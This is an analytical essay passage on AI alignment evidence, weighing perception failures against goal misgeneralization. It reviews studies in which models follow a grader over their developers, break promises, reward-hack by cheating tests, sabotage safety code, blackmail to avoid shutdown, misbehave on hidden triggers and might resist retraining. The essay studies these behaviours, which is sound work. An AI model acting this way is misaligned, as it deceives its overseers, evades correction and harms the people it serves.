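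Why would training settle on one rule when two fit equally well? Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, offer a simple model. Suppose a system behaves like a mixture of fixed policies π₁, π₂ and so on, and follows policy *i* with probability

*wᵢ* = e^(*ηᵢ*) / Σ e^(*ηⱼ*),

where training adjusts the numbers *η*. Let *rᵢ* be the average reward that policy *i* earns on the training tasks, and *r̄* the average for the whole mixture. Gradient ascent then changes *ηᵢ* at the rate *wᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *r̄*). Policies that earn less than the maximum eventually disappear. If two policies both earn the maximum, the one that started with more weight pulls further ahead of the other. What either would do on other tasks makes no difference, because it does not appear in the formula.

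To demonstrate this, they taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters. "Alice" answered science questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refused the same questions labelled "Distribution: B", while "Bob" did the reverse. At first the model imitated each character about half the time. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning only on questions with the first label. Its accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on identical questions with the second label fell from 40% to zero. The fall happened because training had selected Alice, who refused those questions, and not because the model had lost any knowledge.

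In another version, the labels were years, and the characters stopped answering after 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on questions from 2025 and then from 2026 fixed the refusals for each year in turn, but the model still refused every question from 2027. This suggests a risk in Christiano's and Carlsmith's suggestion that developers keep training a system on its recent work, because the system could learn that the boundary of its training has moved without learning to behave well beyond it.

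These failures are entirely artificial, as Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge. None of the characters answered questions from 2027, so training had no good policy to select. A real model would probably have some tendency to answer questions regardless of their label, and this would earn as much reward as the other tendencies. According to the formula, the outcome would then depend on how strong that tendency was at the start of training. The experiments prove that a model can succeed in training and still behave badly elsewhere, even when the tasks are the same, but not that this is common.

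### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

The rule "pick A" earns reward only where A is right, while a rule such as "work out what the grader rewards and do that" would earn reward in almost any training environment. The grader is whatever automated process scores the model's outputs. As long as it rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for high scores behaves exactly like one that aims to do what the developers intend.

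*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell whether a model is following the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then do the same task. If the first copy is less honest than the second, the model is following the grader.

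The documents have to describe both parties because models draw inferences about one from the other. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. When the model read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must want that style too, and adopted it.

They applied the method to OpenAI's o3, using versions saved at different points of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise was the way to complete the work. The versions broke the promise at the following rates:

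| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

For other tasks, the researchers measured the gap in log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a rate *p*, so that rates near 0% or 100% remain comparable. On that scale, the gap in the table grows from about 0.75 to 4.2. Across 14 coding tasks that measured harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the late version also followed the grader more than the early one did. The model's response to conflicts between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed much less between versions, so the late version was not simply better at absorbing documents.

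This is the best evidence so far that ordinary training can produce something like a wrong goal that tests would miss. The researchers planted the beliefs, but the tendency to follow the grader arose on its own in a real training run, and the tasks were similar to those the model had trained on. The mechanism is unlike a perception failure, though. To follow its grader, a model has to predict accurately what the grader will reward and distinguish that from what everyone else wants, so better perception would make the problem worse.

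The evidence is limited because it comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from versions without the safety training that a released model gets. The method also failed one check. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a different known party, and tried to recover which party each model was trained to please. They succeeded with the grader and the leadership, but on three of four tasks the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model.

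### Bad behaviour that spreads

Some training has a much broader effect than intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and others reported that teaching a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the work, adds new experiments.

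Researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score how harmful its answers were. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

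Models did not become broadly misaligned when trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but they did not become broadly misaligned either. So the misalignment seems to come from what the code implied about the assistant's intentions, not from the code alone.

Betley and colleagues induced this failure by training on bad examples, so it is not a case of good training that went wrong. The test questions were ordinary, and a developer who put them to the new model would have noticed the problem. But the researchers could also train a model to misbehave only when a certain word appeared in the request, and tests without that word would find nothing. They describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and they distinguish it from goal misgeneralization.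 The behaviour also does not resemble a misread input.

Emergent misalignment is more worrying if it can start from ordinary training. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about reward hacks, which are ways to earn a high score by cheating, such as making a program exit before the tests can fail. They then trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic's own training in which these hacks worked. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. It cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage AI safety code 12% of the time when asked to work on it. After standard safety training with chat conversations, it behaved well in chats but continued to misbehave in tasks where it acted on its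 own.

That last result is close to what the opacity argument predicts, because tests in chat would have shown a well-behaved model. The failure was partly natural, since the environments were real and nobody trained the model to sabotage anything, but the researchers had told it how to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) suggests how a model might learn to cheat by accident. When just 1% of a model's training examples contained cheating, later reinforcement learning brought the cheating back and spread it to other kinds of task.

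Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the spread from cheating to broader misbehaviour in Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that cheating was the way to pass. The model became more willing to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, or to frame a colleague, only in runs where it learned to cheat.

They also confirmed a remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues had found, called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions say that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but the misbehaviour does not spread. Another team that tried to reproduce the work found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, so the remedy may depend on the model.

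Jose and Stastny hoped to get the same protection by first training the model on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model then said it approved of reward hacking and defended this view in debate. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than it did without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. So a model's stated beliefs can be a poor guide to how further training will change it. Højmark and colleagues plant beliefs in the same way, but they rely on how a model acts before any further training, so this problem affects their results less.

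### Good behaviour that spreads

If narrow training can spread bad behaviour, it should also be able to spread good behaviour, and there is now fairly strong evidence that it can. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a naturally occurring failure in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid a shutdown. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of chats, whereas the tests gave them tools and let them act. Kutasov and colleagues think the models fell back on what they had learned earlier from stories about AI. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the scenario called the AI by a different name, although the name has no bearing on the ethics.

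Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation, in scenarios much like the tests, only reduced its misalignment rate from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

The most efficient training data was very different from the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. A model trained on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations did as well on the tests as one trained on about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and it did better on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour. Good behaviour carried over from giving advice to taking action, even though the model wasn't trained on the action itself.

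This counts against the idea that learned values must fail as soon as conditions change. It also supports a worry about testing, because the model trained on test-like scenarios improved more on the tests than in general. The evaluations used fictional scenarios, and Anthropic was assessing its own models. The company says its methods have improved its models since Opus 4.5, but Mythos 5, which attacked a software maintainer, came later still.

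Emergent misalignment is also easier to reverse than its breadth suggests. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences. Its average score on four measures of misalignment rose from 0.03 to 0.49. They then trained it on 2,000 harmless examples, which brought the score down to between 0.05 and 0.08, whether the examples were correct medical advice, correct financial advice, general-knowledge questions or practice at recognising its own writing. A deeply held wrong goal would presumably not disappear after brief training on general-knowledge questions. Most of the misaligned models in the study gave many inconsistent answers when asked who they were, which also suggests a disrupted character more than a coherent bad one.

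The same kind of training was less reliable as prevention than as repair. Qwen2.5 became more misaligned when the researchers trained it on correct financial or medical advice and then on risky financial advice than when they trained it on the risky advice alone. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can leave a model that passes the usual tests but still misbehaves when something in the request resembles its bad training.

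Developers may be able to influence which lesson a model takes from good examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended principles before the usual alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents. So examples of good behaviour do not by themselves determine a model's values, as the opacity argument holds, but developers can partly choose the values that the examples leave open.

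### Whether better concepts produce better values

The studies so far look for failures of values and then compare them with failures of perception. Two others test the connection directly. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2023) considers a machine that learns what people want by watching them. If someone walks the long way round a hedge because they haven't noticed a gap in it, a machine that assumes they saw the gap will conclude that they like the longer path. It has observed the behaviour correctly but learned a wrong value, because its picture of the situation differs from the person's.

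Their remedy is to infer both things at once. The machine asks which combination of concepts *c* and reward *R* best explains the behaviour, using

*p*(*c*, *R* | behaviour) ∝ *p*(behaviour | *c*, *R*) *p*(*c*) *p*(*R*).

In experiments, people reasoned similarly, taking into account how the person they were watching saw the situation. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone cannot determine a goal still applies, because the answer depends on the prior beliefs *p*(*c*) and *p*(*R*). But this kind of inference does show one way a mismatch in perception becomes an error in values.

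Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested how learning programs were affected when they represented similarity between actions differently from people. They gave the programs short descriptions of actions and rewarded each choice according to how people had judged that action on morality, honesty, fairness and other values. Programs whose representations of similarity more closely matched people's generalized better to new actions and made fewer harmful choices while learning.

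This directly supports a link between perception and values, and it suggests that work on human-like vision, such as Muttenthaler's, could help with values too. But the researchers induced the differences in a simple setting, where every choice received an accurate human judgment. The results show that poor concepts make values harder to learn, but not that good concepts are enough. The late version of o3 gives reason to doubt that they are, because it could distinguish what its developers wanted from what its grader rewarded and still often did the latter.

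## How far the argument from opacity can rest on perception failures

Few studies look directly at what a model pursues, and those that do, like the one on o3, are recent. Perception failures are plentiful and easy to reproduce, so people who argue that nobody can verify what an AI system wants often use them as evidence instead. Their argument has four premises: passing tests doesn't settle what a system has learned, this applies to goals as well as skills, some errors will be the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and such pursuit by a powerful system could be catastrophic. Perception failures support some of these premises much better than others.

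### Which of the many systems that pass

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares turn the point about tests into a forecast, using what critics call a counting argument. Developers adjust a network until it behaves well in training, without choosing how it does so. Very many possible systems would behave well in training, and only a tiny fraction of all possible goals would be good for people. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". *IABIED Book Review*, a summary of the book's case and the replies to it, compares their confidence to that of someone who doesn't know the winning lottery number but can still be almost sure that a particular ticket will lose.

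The comparison works only if every ticket has a similar chance. For each system *i* that would pass the tests, let *wᵢ* be the probability that training produces it. The chance that a system is good, given that it passed, is then

*P*(good | pass) = (sum of *wᵢ* over the good systems) / (sum of *wᵢ* over all systems that pass).

If a million systems would pass and ten of them are good, the chance that training produces a good one depends on how likely it is to produce each system. The chance is one in 100,000 if training is equally likely to produce any of the million, and about 50% if it is 100,000 times as likely to produce each good system as each bad one.

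Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on counting in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement. They argue that gradient descent tends to produce whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour, much as evolution gave squirrels an urge to hoard nuts and no understanding of winter. They add that "do what is genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the person say you're being helpful" fit a chatbot's training data equally well, so the data can't determine which one it learns. They think current chatbots are learning the second, and cite flattery that continues even when the user is at risk of psychosis. This version of the argument has the same structure as CoinRun and needs only two candidates. It also assumes that training tends to produce easy mechanisms, which is a claim about *w*, not about how many systems would pass.

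Zack M. Davis thinks AI will quite probably kill everyone, but rejects the counting argument. A defender of the book had illustrated that argument with a drawing in which a few lines stand for the tests, and a great many strange shapes fit the lines as well as the intended shape does. Davis replied that many different settings of a network's parameters compute the same function. Simple functions tend to occupy large regions of settings with about the same low loss, and gradient descent is more likely to end up in a large region than a small one. So training favours simple functions over complicated ones that fit the data just as well.

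*IABIED Book Review* cites other critics, who add that the same kind of counting would show that neural networks can't generalize at all. A function picked uniformly at random from all those that label the CIFAR-10 training pictures correctly would get about 10% of new pictures right, no better than guessing, because its answers on new pictures would be unrelated to its answers on the training pictures. The standard network that Ilyas and colleagues used got 95.3% right.

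Davis doubts that the counting argument is true even of image classifiers, which should be its easiest case. Adversarial examples show that a classifier has learned something its makers did not intend, but many come from non-robust features, which are regularities in the data that the makers failed to notice. Davis also cites experiments that suggest training is fairly orderly. Draxler and colleagues (2018) found that a continuous path of low loss can connect the results of separate training runs, and Moschella and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on different data can reuse each other's internal representations without further training. But the book suggests that an AI's preferences might be chaotic enough for two attempts to give different results. Davis asks how developers could turn a raw language model into a useful assistant by rewarding the answers people are likely to approve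 of if training were that unpredictable.

The book's defenders had two main replies. One was that selection controls only the traits it acts on. Tigers are bright orange because the animals they hunt can hardly tell orange from green, so a coat that stands out to people does little harm to a tiger's hunting. Developers may likewise leave some trait of an AI system free to vary because none of their tests depends on it. On this view, a preference for simple functions would help somewhat, but not enough.

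The other reply was that simple does not mean safe. The simplest function that fits the data may look bizarre to people, and developers who don't know which data would single out good values won't get good values, however orderly the training is. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) supports this reply. According to a statistical theory that the paper reviews, learning can favour a simpler, less accurate solution over a more accurate and more complex one. In a standard approximation, the favoured solution is the one with the lowest value of

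*nL* + *λ* log *n*,

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the solution's average loss and *λ* measures its complexity. Take a crude rule with a loss of 0.010 and a complexity of 10, and an accurate rule with a loss of 0.002 and a complexity of 50. With 1,000 examples the totals are about 79 and 347, so the crude rule wins. With 100,000 examples they are about 1,115 and 776, and the accurate rule wins. Human values are complex, so the paper warns that many sets of training data may lead to solutions that are simplistic and dangerous.

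Davis accepts much of this. Davis does not claim that alignment is easy, and allows that a more careful counting argument might succeed. Davis wants the pessimists to argue that the simplest function that fits the data is bad, and to explain why developers can't choose better data. Davis also expects the danger to grow as developers rely more on reinforcement learning and on data that AI systems generate too quickly for people to inspect.

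The disagreement affects how much people can learn from experiments. If training is chaotic, an experiment on one system reveals little about the next. If training is orderly but people don't know what their data imply, they can find out by experiment, provided they do so before the system is dangerous.

The premise that passing tests doesn't establish what a system has learned holds either way, because it requires only one unintended alternative that would also pass. Perception failures are excellent evidence for this premise. The network trained on the spheres made no errors in 20 million random tests, yet it still misclassified some points close to ordinary ones. But perception failures don't show that training is equally likely to produce any of the systems that would pass, and the findings about non-robust features are evidence that it isn't.

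### From failures of perception to failures of goals

A failure of perception makes a failure of goals more likely only to the extent that it would be less expected if goals were going to turn out well. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the goals of advanced AI systems will misgeneralize under familiar conditions, and let *E* be the observation that learned perception sometimes fails under familiar conditions. Suppose someone gives *H* a probability of 30% before considering *E*. They think *E* was 95% likely if *H* is true, since training that leaves gaps in goals would almost certainly leave gaps in perception too. But they think *E* was 80% likely even if *H* is false, because sensors miss things, rare scenes are rare in the data, and attackers can search for errors. Bayes' theorem then gives

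*P*(*H* | *E*) = (0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.845 ≈ 34%.

All the driverless-car crashes and doctored pandas together have moved this person by about four percentage points. The important quantity is the likelihood ratio, 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. The following table applies the same calculation to other evidence, with figures that are equally illustrative:

| Evidence | Likelihood if goals misgeneralize | Likelihood if they don't | Ratio | Probability, starting from 30% |
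|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception sometimes fails | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 34% |
| Perception never fails | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 10% |
| Perception fails in a way closely tied to goals | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 50% |
| A goal fails under direct observation | 60% | 15% | 4 | 63% |

A single observed goal failure with a ratio of 4 shifts the estimate far more than the whole record of perception failures. The table also shows why it matters whether perception failures fade with progress. Nearly everyone expected these failures, so their presence is weak evidence, but their complete disappearance would be surprising and would lower the 30% to about 10%.

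Collecting more crashes cannot make up for a weak likelihood ratio, because perception failures are not independent evidence about goals. Once the first few have shown that learned perception has gaps, further failures are almost certain whether or not goals have gaps too. Ten independent observations with a ratio of 1.19 would raise the probability from 30% to about 70%, but ten perception failures would raise it much less.

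To make the ratio larger, researchers would have to find a kind of perception failure that is unlikely unless goals also go wrong, such as one that shares a cause with goal failures. A perception failure would be evidence about goals if the models with the most fragile vision also had the least stable values, or if a training method that fixed one also reliably fixed the other. The experiments by Wynn and colleagues, in which programs with more human-like concepts learned values better, are a first step toward showing such a link. The ratio is also larger when the failing model supplies the reward for another system than when one car crashes because its view was blocked, where the ratio is close to 1.

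A directly observed failure doesn't automatically earn a ratio of 4 either. A model that researchers train on bad examples would probably behave badly whether or not ordinary training goes wrong. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Anthropic's descriptions of its models Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would lead a reader to expect very good alignment, but the models often seem misaligned in practice. For example, AI models seem to barely try on writing and conceptual tasks that are hard to check. This informal report concerns unprompted behaviour in ordinary use that no developer wanted, so it is much more relevant to goals than a misread photograph is. But it is one researcher's impression, and poor work on a hard task might also come from a lack of skill. The late version of o3 followed its grader in controlled comparisons, and that evidence deserves a higher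 ratio than either of these.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Perception failures don't help show that a system's errors will amount to pursuing a wrong aim, since even an image classifier gives the same wrong label every time it receives the same picture.

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (January 2026), Hägele and colleagues looked for evidence on this by splitting errors into bias and variance. For example, if a car that is supposed to stop at a line always stops 3 metres past it, its error is all bias. If another car stops 3 metres past the line half the time and 3 metres short the other half, its error is all variance. Both cars have an average squared error of 9.

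| | Average stopping point | Squared bias | Variance | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent car | 3 metres past the line | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Scattered car | On the line | 0 | 9 | 1 |

If the scattered car planned each stop nine times and used the average, its expected squared error would fall from 9 to 1. Averaging would not help the consistent car. But we can't tell from the figures why the consistent car overshoots. It may have a badly adjusted sensor, or it may stop late to save time.

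For multiple-choice questions, the researchers applied the same idea to probabilities, defining squared bias as the KL divergence between the right answer and the model's average answer, and variance as the average divergence between that average and the individual attempts. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, up to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from GPQA, which covers hard science problems, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. The models also repaired real software in SWE-bench and answered questions designed to reveal risky attitudes. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, its answer changed in nearly every sample.

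Errors scattered more when models reasoned for longer, but extra reasoning alone does not explain this. When the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning, accuracy rose and, except for Sonnet 4, the errors on GPQA became slightly more consistent. Errors scattered widely when a model happened to reason longer than it usually did on the same question. Perhaps a larger budget lets a model correct its mistakes, whereas an unusually long attempt is often one that has gone wrong.

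The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, and bias stayed the same. An AI system that acts in the world usually can't average over attempts like this, because it can't undo an action and try again.

In the experiment closest to the question about goals, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimizer moving step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, ½(*x* − *b*)ᵀ*A*(*x* − *b*), where *b* is the lowest point and *A* sets the bowl's shape. The models learned to predict each step, then had to descend on their own. Larger models got closer to the bottom, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The team infers that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

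If that carried over to advanced AI, the danger that it would steadily pursue a wrong goal would be smaller than pessimists think. But every training example in this experiment pointed to the same lowest point. In CoinRun, two goals fitted the training equally well, and an agent could learn the wrong one without making any mistake in training. This experiment can't show how often that happens, because it had only one goal to learn.

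Hägele and colleagues recognise a related limit. They divide bias into the model's failure to meet its training objective and the objective's failure to capture what people wanted. They believe the objectives in their tasks had no meaningful error. When an objective is wrong, they worry that this error will come to dominate, because greater capability could remove the other errors but not this one. They agree with Ngo and colleagues on this point, and their forecast of scattered accidents therefore depends on developers rewarding the right thing.

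RobertM's objection that the measure describes the makeup of the error and not its size also applies to trends. If squared bias falls from 10 to 1 while variance falls from 10 to 4, variance's share of the error rises from 50% to 80%, even though the system has become more consistent in absolute terms.

Evidence that a system steadily pursues an unwanted result has to come from cases in which it adapts its behaviour to reach that result. Mythos 5 may be one such case, because it continued its attack in every rerun that supplied all the corrections about the maintainer, but this consistency does not prove that it had an aim. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* contains a dispute over whether models such as Opus adapt to what they believe a grader wants or just act on an overpowering urge. An urge would produce the same bad behaviour whether or not it earned approval,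 so researchers can test for the difference by changing what earns approval, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

### From odd behaviour to a bid for power

MIRI argues that an advanced AI system with no real concern for people would very probably try to take power from them and kill them all if it had the chance. The argument combines orthogonality, the claim that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, with instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with almost any goal will have reason to seek resources and survival because both are useful for achieving it.

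Both ideas apply to a system that has a lasting goal, and odd behaviour on some inputs doesn't show that a system has one. The classifier that mistook a panda for a gibbon had no goal that more resources would serve. A chatbot that denies that 5+8 is 13 is applying a habit in the wrong place, and control over more computers would not serve that habit. Odd behaviour becomes a bid for power only if the system has an aim beyond its current task, sees that power would serve that aim, and has a real opportunity to gain it. Carlsmith's case for tolerating some error depends on how rarely these conditions will occur together.

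Barnett and colleagues have another objection to using current oddities as a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares list strange incidents as signs of alien drives, but Barnett and colleagues argue that every item on the list is recognisably human behaviour, such as antisemitism like Hitler's. They think the most plausible risks are those that already have direct precedents, such as flattery and reward hacking. Their objection weakens the claim that the drives are alien, although a human-like drive can also lead to a bid for power, as Hitler's career shows.

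Pessimists reply that a system's goals are further from the intended ones than its present behaviour suggests. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used the example of food to explain why a mostly helpful AI should not reassure people. A taste for sweet and fatty things led early humans to eat fairly well, and the gap between that taste and good nutrition hardly mattered until people could make Oreos and Doritos. Similarly, a small gap between what an AI pursues and what its developers want could become large once the AI has new technology.

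They also reply that one failure may be enough to prevent any further repairs. If an ordinary product has ten hidden defects and engineers repair each one after it causes an accident, they will have a sound product after ten accidents. But if one defect would end their ability to make repairs, fixing the other nine won't protect them from it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a first superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but usually can't repair after launch. According to *IABIED Book Review*, a system with the wrong goal would also have a reason to resist retraining, because retraining would make it achieve less of that goal.

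Critics answer that neural networks tolerate internal changes better than spacecraft do. Engineers can often swap two neighbouring layers of a language model with little effect on its performance, while swapping a rocket's fuel tank for a fin would destroy the rocket. But a network that tolerates internal changes may still fail on a well-chosen input. KataGo, for example, might lose little strength after a layer swap and still misread a ring of stones.

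The reply that one failure may be enough is sound if that failure leads a capable system to take control or prevent correction. Perception failures make it plausible that a complex learned system will have some hidden failure, but they don't show how many hidden failures would lead to either outcome. A system that controlled weapons could do enormous harm just by misreading an input, but that would be an accident, and preventing it would not require knowing the system's goals.

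### Distrusting tests and forecasting goals

People use perception failures to argue that a good test record is weak evidence that a system's goals are sound, and also that its goals are probably bad. The first conclusion has much better evidence, and the second does not follow from it.

Return to the person who thinks there is a 30% chance that a system's goals are bad, and suppose the system passes its tests. Assume that a system with good goals always passes. If the tests would catch bad goals 90% of the time, the chance of bad goals after a pass is

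(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70) ≈ 4%.

Now the person learns about adversarial examples and the blind spot in KataGo, and decides that the tests would catch bad goals only 20% of the time. The chance after a pass becomes

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70) ≈ 26%.

The change from 4% to 26% is large, and a company could reasonably decide not to deploy the system because of it. But this reasoning can't raise the figure above 30%, however useless the tests turn out to be, because learning that a test is uninformative only returns people to what they believed before the test.

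The forecast of bad goals therefore depends mainly on the starting figure. Someone who accepts the counting argument might start at 90%, then drop to about 47% if the AI passes the strong tests, or 88% if it passes the weak ones. Someone who expects training on human text to produce roughly human values would start much lower. Perception failures hardly affect the starting figure, so they can't settle who is right.

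For some decisions, distrust of the tests is enough. One of the book's defenders told Davis that the burden of proof should fall on those who say they know how to build such systems safely. By that standard, critics don't have to show that an AI's goals will be bad, only that nobody has adequately shown they will be good. The standard is demanding where the stakes are extreme. To reduce the chance of bad goals from 30% to one in 1,000 with a single round of testing, developers would need tests that catch about 99.8% of the systems with bad goals. They would also need to know that the tests were that good. Nine rounds of attack and repair on KataGo did not give its testers that assurance, even though Go is a board game with exact rules.
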